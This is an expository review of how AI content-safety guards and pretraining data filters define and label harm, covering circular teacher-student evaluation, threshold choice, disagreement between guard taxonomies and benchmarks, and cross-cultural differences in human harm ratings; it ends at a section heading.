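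It may not help the forum post, though. In the self-inflicted harm category, resources for addiction rehabilitation are topical and "instructional content for substance abuse" is toxic. The post gives instructions and doesn't ask anyone to stop, so GPT-4o could reasonably label it toxic. Mendu and colleagues based their distinction on intent, but neither description covers the post's intent, which is to prevent overdoses among people who will take the drug anyway.

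The results for this category also suggest that a student model can closely copy a questionable standard. Only 59 percent of GPT-4o's toxic labels for self-inflicted harm matched the experts' labels, yet HarmFormer reproduced GPT-4o's labels in this category with an F1 of 0.88. Its F1 for hate and violence was only 0.51. In that category, GPT-4o had trouble with pages that report hateful statements without endorsing them, and most of HarmFormer's false alarms were on such pages. One explanation is that GPT-4o's errors on self-inflicted harm followed a pattern that the student could learn, while its labels on news reports were more erratic. The evidence is thin, because the experts found only 12 toxic pages on self-inflicted harm and the 59 percent is based on about 17 of GPT-4o's labels.

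### Tests labeled by the teacher

Mendu and colleagues scored GPT-4o against the experts' labels, but scored its student, HarmFormer, against GPT-4o's labels. The models' overall F1 scores for toxic pages, 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for HarmFormer, therefore don't show that HarmFormer outperformed GPT-4o. On a separate test set from OpenAI, which GPT-4o had not labeled, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and HarmFormer scored 0.73.

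An evaluation is circular if the teacher also labels the test set, because the score then measures agreement with the teacher. Suppose a teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 test texts by the standard of the team that wrote the definition. A student that copies all of the teacher's labels scores 100%, while one that corrects 50 of the errors and copies the rest scores 95%. By the team's standard, the first student is 90% accurate and the second is 95% accurate.

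| Student | Score against the teacher's labels | Score against the team's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every label | 100% | 90% |
| Corrects half the errors | 95% | 95% |

A team that saw only the first column would choose the worse student.

Maini and colleagues used held-out teacher labels as their "ground truth". Llama Guard 3 found only 10 percent of the texts that these labels scored 1 or more, and Maini and colleagues concluded that existing filters perform very poorly on the task. But their scale gives points for mild profanity and passing mentions of alcohol, which Llama Guard 3 was not built to flag, so the low figure mainly reflects a difference in definitions.

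Da Cruz Filho and colleagues avoided circularity by never using the teacher's output as test labels. Their benchmark has 6,361 prompts, including 600 harmless ones that test for false alarms, and the labels come from the prompts' source datasets. However, they chose among candidate teachers by running them on the same benchmark, which may slightly inflate the chosen teacher's score.

On this benchmark, Llama Guard 3 missed 1,520 of the 5,761 harmful prompts. If its labels had been the answer key, those prompts would have counted as safe, and any student that flagged one would have been marked wrong. DistilBERT caught 77.1 percent of the harmful prompts and its teacher 73.6 percent, but DistilBERT also flagged 10.3 percent of the harmless ones, compared with the teacher's 4.8 percent. A student's boundary between harmful and harmless can therefore differ from its teacher's, partly because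 of choices such as the weights.

Independent labels can still be wrong. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had to translate each dataset's categories into their own seven, and they have not checked the results against human judgment.

Circularity can also affect the conclusions researchers draw from a sound test. The teacher and all the students did badly on harmful advice. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that the category must be poorly defined, since models of such different sizes failed in the same way. They may be right, but the students learned from the teacher's labels, so their failures are not independent evidence.

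### Choosing a threshold by its effects

Anthropic's researchers tested filters by training new models on the filtered data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They experimented with six ways of scoring documents, some of them variants of the same idea:

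- They trained a small language model on labeled harmful and harmless examples.
- They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written definition, which they call a constitution, and had it flag violations. They tried two versions.
- They compared how well an ordinary model and one specialized in weapons material could predict a document. A document that the specialized model predicted much better was probably about weapons.
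- They trained a very cheap classifier on words and pairs of words.
- They counted how densely a document mentioned substances and other names on a list.

The researchers had no labeled documents for testing these methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. It wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary science questions. A version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a constitution scored highest on this test, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small trained model at 0.94.

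The ranking didn't hold on real data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model, either alone or with Sonnet as a second step. Adding Sonnet made the filter worse, and the new model's performance on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the ones Claude wrote, and that labeled examples may convey a subtle definition of harm better than a prompt does.

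They then compared the effects of different thresholds for the small model. At a threshold of 0.939, filtering reduced a new model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for prose, code, math and general knowledge did not fall significantly.

Choosing a threshold also implies a judgment about which mistakes are worse. The score s is probably not a true probability of harm, and 0.939 is probably just where this filter gave a good result. If s were a true probability, it would make sense to remove a text whenever s times the damage from keeping a harmful text exceeded (1 − s) times the damage from losing a harmless one. A threshold of 0.939 would then mean that losing a harmless document is about 15 times as bad as keeping one about weapons, which probably no one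 at Anthropic believes.

Choosing a threshold this way is better than relying on agreement with a teacher, because it measures how filtering affects the model. But the choice of benchmarks still determines what counts as damage. A drug filter could remove every page on avoiding an overdose without lowering the model's scores on tests of prose, code and math.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept their threshold at 0.5 for a similar reason. The data they set aside for tuning contained no harmless prompts, so the filter had nothing to flag by mistake, and lowering the threshold would always have looked like an improvement.

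### When several models must agree

Teams can also use several labeling models and keep only the labels on which all of them agree. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for its benchmark, GuardZoo. Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic labeled 32,460 conversations from existing datasets. The team accepted a label only if all three models agreed on whether the conversation was safe and, if not, which categories it violated. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations, or 62 percent.

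Requiring unanimity is very effective at filtering out individual models' quirks. If each of three models mislabels 10 percent of texts and their errors are independent, all three are right on 72.9 percent of texts and all three are wrong on 0.1 percent, so about one in 700 unanimous labels is wrong. A rule that only one model applies, such as Claude Haiku's apparent objection to chatbots giving regulated advice, would produce a disagreement and stay out of the data.

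The calculation fails when the models share a bias. Suppose the same three models also make the same error on 2 percent of texts, such as flagging all advice on drug doses. The models agree on those labels, so the rule keeps them all. It discards more than a quarter of the other texts, so the shared error rises to almost 3 percent of what remains. Adding more models with similar training would discard still more of the other texts without removing the shared error. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that the companies trained them differently.

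Discarding the disputed texts also has a drawback. In GuardZoo, it would have removed 12,327 conversations, many of them probably close to the harm boundary. A student model trained on the rest would learn mostly from obvious cases, such as an advertisement for drugs and a recipe for soup. It would still have to score the forum post, whose vocabulary is closer to the advertisement's. A test set built from unanimous labels would hide the problem because it would contain few borderline posts.

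Mo and colleagues instead sent the disputed conversations to people, who chose the final labels using the definitions and some standard examples. This keeps the difficult cases in the data, although a single final label doesn't record any disagreement. It also means that people review only the texts on which the models differed. If all three models had flagged the forum post, no person would have reviewed it. A team would have some chance of finding a shared error if people also checked a random sample of the unanimous labels.

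*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that aims to remove careless labels while preserving consistent disagreement between groups. The model uses information about labelers' backgrounds to tell the two apart. On synthetic data where groups disagreed systematically, it recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods of combining labels. To use it on posts about safer drug use, a team would need labels from nurses, drug users and others who might see the posts differently.

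## Where finished guards disagree

A company that wants to screen a chatbot usually picks a finished guard rather than training its own, and so adopts the developers' choices about definitions, labels and thresholds. Suppose a chatbot gives a user the forum's advice on double-strength MDMA and several guards check the answer. Llama Guard 3 covers the use of regulated substances, and one of NVIDIA's guards has a category called "Controlled/Regulated Substances". The categories of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, include unauthorized drug production but not drug use, although its self-harm category covers dangerous activities that could cause serious injury. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which compares the categories of 11 products, lists only hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm for Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, and the advice fits none of those well.

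If these guards disagreed about the answer, one of them might lack a category for it. Two guards with the same category might apply it more or less strictly, or respond to different features of the text. Or one guard might misapply its own definition. Published comparisons often don't separate these causes, but some of their results clearly point to one.

### Similar totals, different categories

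*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared how three guards labeled nearly 7,000 answers to dangerous questions. The guards were Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma. The answers came from five open models, each given 346 questions under four conditions. The conditions differed in whether the model received Wikipedia articles and whether those articles contained the answer.

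Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard agreed with a kappa of 0.66. ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were 0.47 and 0.48. The overall flag rates were fairly close, but the rates for particular subjects were not:

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
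| Drugs | 15.0% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma screens for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. Fraud doesn't fit any of these, so ShieldGemma's taxonomy probably explains most of the gap in the first two rows. A bank that compared only the totals might choose ShieldGemma and get almost no protection against answers about fraud.

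Llama Guard 3 flagged about half as many answers about chemical weapons as ShieldGemma did, even though it has a category for indiscriminate weapons, so a missing category can't explain the difference. Llama Guard 3 may be less strict, or it may respond to different features, such as whether an answer gives instructions or describes a past attack. The study has no human harm labels, so we can't tell which guard was closer to anyone's judgment.

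WildGuard's harm labels seem to depend strongly on whether a response supplies what the user asked for. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also checked whether each response correctly answered the dangerous question. WildGuard's harm labels agreed with that check about as well (kappa 0.67) as they did with Llama Guard 3's labels.

In the main results, a response counts as unsafe if at least two of the three guards flagged it. Since ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, a fraud answer counts as unsafe only if both other guards flag it. The same rule therefore requires stronger evidence of harm for fraud than for weapons.

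Taxonomies also change between versions of a product. Llama Guard went from six categories to 14. The first Aegis taxonomy had 13, and its successor has 12 core categories and nine finer ones, according to *Opir* (2026). A company that updates its guard may therefore change its definition of harm without meaning to.

### Benchmarks have policies too

Developers test guards on benchmarks, which are public sets of labeled texts. Those labels also follow somebody's definition of harm, so a guard that follows a different definition scores lower.

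The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much this can matter. It compares guards on prompts from several benchmarks, including Aegis, whose policy is fairly strict, and OpenAI's moderation dataset, whose policy is more permissive. The table gives F1 scores, and its last two rows are the same guard in two modes.

| Guard | Aegis | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.89 | 0.72 |
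| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 0.76 | 0.81 |

WildGuard beats ShieldGemma by 19 points on Aegis but loses to it by 10 on OpenAI's dataset. Someone who saw only one of these results would be confident about which guard is better, but their choice would depend on which dataset they saw.

The Qwen team found that labels for users' prompts were less consistent than labels for chatbots' responses. They suggest that some benchmark developers allow borderline prompts because they expect the chatbot to respond safely, while others want to stop such prompts before they reach the chatbot. The first group could accept a question about taking MDMA more safely that the second would label unsafe, even if both would approve of the same answer.

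Researchers sometimes treat a difference in policy as a labeling mistake. *CourtGuard* (2026) presents a system that retrieves written policies and has language models argue over whether a text violates them. In one example, a chatbot recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. The JailJudge benchmark labels this response safe, but *CourtGuard* gives "unsafe" as the correct label, citing a policy against false information that could harm the public.

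Most people would agree that the advice is dangerous. But the new label corrects the benchmark only if JailJudge's labelers were supposed to apply the same policy, and they may have been checking for something else. A guard can score higher when its policy matches the one behind the labels. *CourtGuard* attributes a competing guard's very good result on the paper's human-verified test to that guard's prompt following the taxonomy behind the test's labels.

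### How Qwen3Guard labels borderline text

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or application. The Qwen team had few examples of such text, so they created the labels from disagreements between models.

1. They collected more than 1.19 million prompts and responses, some labeled by people. Several Qwen models labeled the rest, and the team combined their votes.
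2. They split the data into two halves.
3. On the first half, they trained a strict guard and a loose one by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples.
4. Both guards labeled the second half. A text on which their labels conflicted became "controversial".
5. They swapped the halves and repeated the process.
6. They split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher to correct remaining label errors.

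Step 3 works because changing the mix of examples moves a guard's scores for borderline texts, much as weighting the unsafe labels does. If 60 of 100 very similar texts are labeled "unsafe", doubling the number of safe examples lowers an ideal guard's score for them from 0.6 to 60/140, or about 0.43. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard now lets them through. Changing the mix this way doesn't change the guard's decision on texts that nearly always get the same label.

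The report contradicts itself on this step. It first explains that extra safe examples make a guard more permissive, as in the calculation above, but then describes the strict guard as the one trained with them. The second statement is probably a slip.

A company chooses whether to count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In Mozilla.ai's software for running guards, described on the page *qwen3 guard*, the company makes this choice with a single setting.

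Strict mode fits Aegis better, and loose mode fits OpenAI's dataset better. Before the final correction of labels, a 4-billion-parameter version without the third label had an F1 of 0.86 on Aegis and 0.70 on OpenAI's dataset. With the third label, it reached 0.91 on Aegis in strict mode and 0.80 on OpenAI's dataset in loose mode. Much of the apparent error on OpenAI's dataset came from applying the wrong policy.

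The report gives the largest Qwen3Guard an average F1 of 0.90 on English prompts, using the better of its two modes on each benchmark. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 0.86, slightly below the 0.87 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen. A company that knows which policy it wants can reasonably choose a mode, but it would match the 0.90 only if it chose the better mode every time.

"Controversial" means that two guards trained on the same labels disagreed about a text, not that people did. A consistent error in those labels, such as flagging all advice on safer drug use, would therefore not show up as controversial.

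### Misses and missing definitions

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven benchmarks into one test. It uses about 200 texts from each, roughly half of them labeled harmful by that benchmark. Hu compared four guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out a set of moral judgments that the guards weren't built to make.

| Guard | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
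| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| Aegis | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 13.1% |

Hu notes that ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful texts in BeaverTails, but its four categories leave out many of the harms in that dataset. If ShieldGemma lets through advice on committing fraud, for example, that is consistent with its definition of harm. A company that wants to block such advice needs a guard with a wider definition, because a more accurate version of ShieldGemma would still let it through.

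Llama Guard 3 covers many more kinds of harm, so missing categories probably explain fewer of its misses. It also raised few false alarms, which suggests that it flags a text only when the signs of harm are stronger. Aegis and WildGuard are harder to compare with the others because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks named after them, so they may have learned the policies behind those labels.

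Some misses may come from the benchmark's labels. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 25 texts from each of six benchmarks. On Aegis, the two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.91) but less closely with the benchmark (0.68 and 0.61). The disagreement with the benchmark amounts to only four or five of the 25 texts, and two labeling models can share a bias. Still, a guard that agreed with both models on those texts would lose points.

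Training several guards on the same labels is a better way to separate differences in how they define harm from differences in ability. Mo and colleagues did this with GuardZoo, the benchmark in which people decided the labels that three models disagreed on. Before retraining, the guards correctly judged whether a conversation was safe 45 to 77 percent of the time. After training on GuardZoo's labels, they were all correct 87 to 89 percent of the time. The smallest Llama Guard 3 went from worst to within two percentage points of the best.

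Training would probably not have closed the original gap so completely if it had come mainly from some guards being too weak to recognize harm. But the guards also learned from training what GuardZoo's conversations look like. On two datasets that Mo and colleagues had held back, the four retrained guards they tested still differed, with F1 scores for unsafe conversations ranging from 0.37 to 0.66.

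### Plain errors

Some labels are wrong under any sensible definition of harm. WildGuard correctly labeled only 77 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito", according to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026). The Allen Institute for AI, which built WildGuard, probably didn't intend it to label such prompts harmful.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports how Llama Guard 3 and a Qwen model labeled the same responses. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged refusals such as "I can't help you make a firearm untraceable", apparently because they mention the dangerous subject. The Qwen model flagged general explanations of how lock picking works, which Llama Guard 3 passed because they weren't direct instructions. Either label for these explanations could be right, depending on whether the definition of harm covers background knowledge.

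Researchers can also find errors by making a change that shouldn't affect the label under any theory of harm. Hu asked general models to answer A to flag a text or B to pass it, then swapped the letters. In four of 12 comparisons, the swap turned a model that mostly raised false alarms into one that mostly missed harm, or the reverse. Gemma 2 missed 6 percent of the immoral actions in one benchmark with the original letters and 46 percent with the letters swapped.

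### Moving the cut-off

A guard's strictness depends partly on its threshold, the score at which it flags a text as unsafe. Llama Guard 3's score is the probability that the first word of its output is "unsafe", according to Microsoft's page for the guard. Developers commonly set the threshold at 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards in Southeast Asian languages, found that F1 for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B peaked at a threshold of around 0.1. At 0.5, these guards would let through many texts that they score at 0.2 or 0.3, so some of their misses are texts they scored as somewhat suspicious.

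The best cut-off depends on the policy behind the test labels, because lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms. A platform for drug users and one for schoolchildren could reasonably use the same guard with different cut-offs. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents a guard with an adjustable cut-off and argues that Qwen3Guard can't offer one because it writes its label as text instead of producing a usable score. Qwen3Guard's three labels give a company only two settings.

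Developers can also build strictness into training. Aegis comes in a permissive and a defensive version, both trained from Llama Guard on the same dataset, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that in a test based on the social network X's policies, the permissive version caught 50 percent of violations, averaged across risk categories, and the defensive version caught 73 percent. Since the two versions also share a taxonomy, strictness must account for most of this gap.

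### Eight evaluators and 112 disputed responses

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on testing models for harmful output. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

Wan and colleagues then applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same 1,040 responses, which two Llama models had given to harmful requests. One evaluator counted a response as harmful unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Three were filters: Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and a classifier from the benchmark HarmBench. The other four were GPT-4o with different prompts. The first author also labeled every response under a written guideline and found 48 harmful.

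All eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses, passing 918 and flagging 10. They disagreed on the other 112, including 39 of the 48 that the author had labeled harmful. Agreement with the author's labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI's endpoint to 0.81 for a GPT-4o prompt that stated its criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer.

Raw accuracy makes these two evaluators look much more alike:

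| Evaluator | Harmful responses missed | Other responses flagged | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no with criteria | 9 | 8 | 98.4% | 0.81 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 0.21 |
| An evaluator that never flags | 48 | 0 | 95.4% | 0 |

The last row is a hypothetical evaluator that never flags anything. It would be more accurate than OpenAI's endpoint because 992 of the 1,040 responses were harmless by the author's labels. The eight evaluators gave identical labels to 928 responses, so the whole difference in accuracy between the first two rows comes from the other 112. The endpoint disagreed with the author's labels on about two thirds of those. An average over all 1,040 responses hides this because most of them were easy.

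The disputed responses show several causes of disagreement. OpenAI's endpoint has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, which is clearly an error. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's endpoint flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o prompt treated it as parody. Whether a joke can count as harmful misinformation depends on how the term is defined.

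The cut-off considerably changed the results for a GPT-4o prompt that rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only ratings of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3 percent for the same ratings. On another prompt's 0 to 10 scale, the rate stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 percent at every cut-off tested, because GPT-4o gave few scores in the middle.

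These choices can reverse a comparison between models. The HarmBench classifier judged 4.4 percent of Llama 2's responses harmful and 1.9 percent of Llama 3's, which makes Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI's endpoint gave 3.5 and 7.7 percent, which makes Llama 3 look more dangerous. The author's labels gave 4.2 and 5.0 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Those labels are one person's judgment, and Wan and colleagues call them a reference point, not the truth. For requests about weapons or hacking, the guideline required only relevant steps or content, but for fake news it required a plausible risk of harm. Another annotator could defend a different rule. Wan and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3 without its usual list of categories, so its results might differ in normal use.

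Guards agree more in other studies, too, when the cases are clear. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.84 when telling refusals from compliance in 200 responses. Their kappa was only 0.66 on the Wikipedia-based answers, many of which described a dangerous subject without giving instructions. The two samples also had different shares of harmful text, which affects kappa. In *MUSE* (2026), WildGuard and a labeling model agreed on 98.3 percent of 1,175 responses, but kappa was only 0.65. In a harder set, they disagreed mostly about responses that partly complied, often in the form of fiction.

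The Qwen team found the same pattern in an experiment with one set of requests, most of them harmful. They trained two versions of a small chatbot to be safer, then had WildGuard and a large Qwen model rate the responses of both. The first version refused 96.6 percent of the requests. WildGuard rated 100 percent of its responses safe, and the Qwen model rated 99.7 percent safe. The second version refused only 5.3 percent and gave answers meant to help without causing harm. Advice on taking MDMA with less risk would be an answer of this kind. WildGuard rated 98.1 percent of the second version's responses safe, but the Qwen model rated only 86.5 percent safe.

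Some benchmarks leave out the texts that evaluators would be most likely to disagree on. *BabelSafe* (2026) keeps a text only if at least four of five labeling models agree on its label. Hu used texts from ToxiGen, a benchmark of remarks about social groups that people rated for toxicity from 1 to 5, but dropped those rated 3. A high score on such a test is therefore little evidence of how well a guard labels borderline texts.

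## Harm across countries, and whose judgments the models match

How someone labels the forum post about double-strength MDMA may depend on where they live. A person from a city with free drug checking might see ordinary health advice, while a person from a country with long prison terms for possession might see encouragement to take a serious risk. To find out whose judgments a labeling model matches, researchers need labels from people in many countries, and few datasets contain them.

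### Eight datasets out of 1,062 candidates

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for datasets in which people judged whether content was safe or offensive and reported where they came from, along with details such as age and gender. They followed citations from well-known safety datasets and searched the papers of the main AI conferences. Only eight of the 1,062 candidate records qualified. None of the eight balanced its raters by both cultural background and demographics, so a difference between two countries' ratings could arise because one country's raters were younger.

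Of the three researchers, Rastogi and Aroyo work at Google DeepMind, and Saakyan did the research as an intern there. They tested some of Google's models, and two of the eight datasets, DIVE and DICES, come from earlier projects by Rastogi and Aroyo. These connections are a reason to read the analysis carefully, though its results don't make Google's models look good.

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents CREHate, one of the eight datasets, which contains 1,580 English posts. For each post, five people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa and Singapore) decided whether it was hate speech, and the majority in each country set that country's label. All five countries gave the same label to 56.2 percent of the posts. One disputed post complained that Malays act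 "holier than thou". The Australian and British majorities called it hate speech, but the majority in Singapore, where Malays are a large minority, did not.

Lee and colleagues also examined why people disagreed about 400 of the posts. Ambiguity in the post, most often sarcasm, accounted for 44.3 percent, and subjective reactions, such as personal bias on a divisive topic, accounted for 37.5 percent. People who read a joke differently disagree about what the post says rather than about what is harmful, so background on the joke might settle many of these cases.

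*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) is a larger dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive they found English comments. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated every comment. Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a social group, such as Christians, Muslims or transgender people. The researchers had chosen half of the comments because earlier raters were split over them, but the comments about social groups divided people even more.

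*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, but people in different countries differed significantly in which kinds of content they considered more severe. People in two countries could therefore agree that a platform should act first on the worst content but disagree about which posts it should remove.

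Much of this evidence concerns insults and hate speech in English. It can show that harm boundaries differ between countries, but it is a poor basis for predicting how people in Singapore or South Africa would label advice on taking half a tablet.

### Separating culture from age, gender and ethnicity

To test whether culture itself matters, Saakyan and colleagues grouped raters using the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two scales capture over 70 percent of the differences between countries in this survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Countries with similar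 positions on these scales and similar histories form a cultural zone. Geography matters less, so the zone called Latin America includes the Philippines.

The researchers placed each rater in a zone, preferably by country of birth or longest residence, because people who have just moved may not have taken on local values. They then fitted a multilevel model, which separates differences between raters from differences between the items they rated:

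rating = β₀ + β_C × zone + β_E × ethnicity + β_A × age + β_G × gender + u + v + ε

- β₀ is the average rating in a reference group.
- β_C is how much higher or lower people from a given zone rate everything, compared with a reference zone. β_E, β_A and β_G do the same for ethnicity, age group and gender.
- u is the rater's own strictness, meaning how far this person's ratings tend to be above or below those of people with the same background.
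- v is the item's severity, meaning how far above or below average people in general rate it.
- ε is whatever remains, including one person's particular reaction to one item.

For yes-or-no labels, they used a version of the model that predicts the probability of "unsafe".

They fitted the model with and without the zones and tested whether including the zones improved the fit more than expected by chance. It did in six of the eight datasets, even after accounting for recorded demographics. The exceptions were DIVE, a set of AI-generated images, and a dataset in which 97 percent of raters came from one zone.

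Cultural zone has a real but small effect on how strict raters are. On its own, it explained an average of about 5 percent of the variance in u, the differences in strictness between raters. Ethnicity, age and gender together also explained about 5 percent. If raters' strictness had a standard deviation of 10 points, accounting for culture would reduce it only to about 9.75, so a person's zone is a very weak predictor of their strictness.

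Even the 5 percent figure depends heavily on CulturalFrames, where zones explained 18.5 percent of the variance in strictness beyond demographics. The average for the other seven datasets is 2.7 percent. Raters from each culture in CulturalFrames judged their own set of images, so some of the difference between zones may come from the images.

However, the model could understate the effect of culture, because it gives each zone a single number for all items. Suppose people in one zone are stricter than others about insults to religion and more relaxed about sexual jokes. The two differences could cancel out and leave β_C near zero, even though people in that zone disagree with others about which items are harmful. Finding such cases requires looking at individual items.

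### Texts that only one group finds unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues divided raters into four quadrants according to whether their country leans traditional or secular and whether it leans toward survival or self-expression. They then looked for items that only one quadrant would find unsafe.

1. For each item, they counted how many raters in each quadrant called it unsafe. On most rating scales, anything above "completely safe" counted as unsafe.
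2. They ignored a quadrant if it had fewer than three ratings for the item, or if all its raters were of the same gender or age group. Where the data allowed, they did the same for ethnicity.
3. They estimated the probability that most people in each quadrant would find the item unsafe, starting from the assumption that any share from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely.
4. They multiplied the probability for one quadrant by the probabilities that the others would *not* find the item unsafe. If the result was above 0.5 for exactly one quadrant, they called the item culturally sensitive.

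One D3CODE comment expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church and asked how many more decades it would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. Step 3 gives a probability of 0.998 that most people in the secular quadrant would accept the comment and 0.984 that most people in the traditional quadrant would not. With only these two quadrants, the result is 0.998 × 0.984, or about 0.98.

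In most of the datasets, about 10 percent of items were culturally sensitive. If a team recruited no raters from the quadrant that objects to such an item, it would probably label the item safe. In DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated by people in the United States and India, only the traditional, survival quadrant objected to 107 of the 130 sensitive items, and only the secular, self-expression quadrant objected to the other 23. A team that recruited all its raters from one of these quadrants would miss the items that only the other objected to.

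The 10 percent figure is a rough estimate, and chance probably accounts for part of it. Suppose two quadrants have five raters each, and every rater has a 40 percent chance of calling an item unsafe. The quadrants then have no cultural difference, but the procedure would still label the item culturally sensitive 27 percent of the time. Items that nearly everyone agrees on would rarely produce such false results, but datasets like D3CODE contain many borderline items. When Saakyan and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of sensitive items fell to about 3 percent.

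### How much people in one country disagree

Lee and colleagues measured the role of chance in CREHate by comparing agreement between countries with agreement between random groups. Pairs of countries gave the same label to 78.8 percent of the posts on average. The researchers also repeatedly drew two groups of five labels per post at random, ignoring nationality, and these groups agreed on about 81 percent. Small panels would therefore disagree on about 19 percent of posts even if they were not divided by country, and dividing them by country adds only about two percentage points.

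Some pairs of countries disagreed more than that average. Australia and the United Kingdom agreed on 83.7 percent of posts, more than random groups did, while Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0 percent. Singapore's annotators were recruited through a different crowdsourcing platform from everyone else's, which could explain part of the difference between Singapore and the other countries.

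D3CODE shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Agreement, measured on a scale like kappa's, ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 between raters from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between a region's raters and people elsewhere. Agreement was low partly because the comments were chosen to be divisive, but raters from Western Europe still agreed with each other only slightly more than with raters from Latin America. Davani and colleagues also sorted raters into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. Agreement reached 0.18 within one group, higher than in any region, but was only 0.07 within another.

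*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreement within one country, the United States. Each of 100 people rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). A language model had written the requests at graded levels of harm, and the researchers mostly chose ones from the middle of that range. One request that divided people was for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm. A nurse, a novelist or someone in danger might ask this, and a rater has to guess who is asking.

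People who had more experience of online abuse or used social media more often tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower ones. But personal traits, including answers to psychological questionnaires, explained only 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent when the analysis included interactions between traits. Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27 percent. These shares aren't comparable with the 5 percent for cultural zones, because that figure covers only differences in strictness between raters. Both results suggest that a team can't predict a person's harm boundary well from demographic facts.

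A country's majority label doesn't show how large the majority is. If 51 percent of people in one country and 49 percent in another consider a comment harmful, the two countries get opposite labels even though their views are almost identical. If the shares are 51 and 95 percent, the countries get the same label even though their views differ much more.

### Are the models' labels Western?

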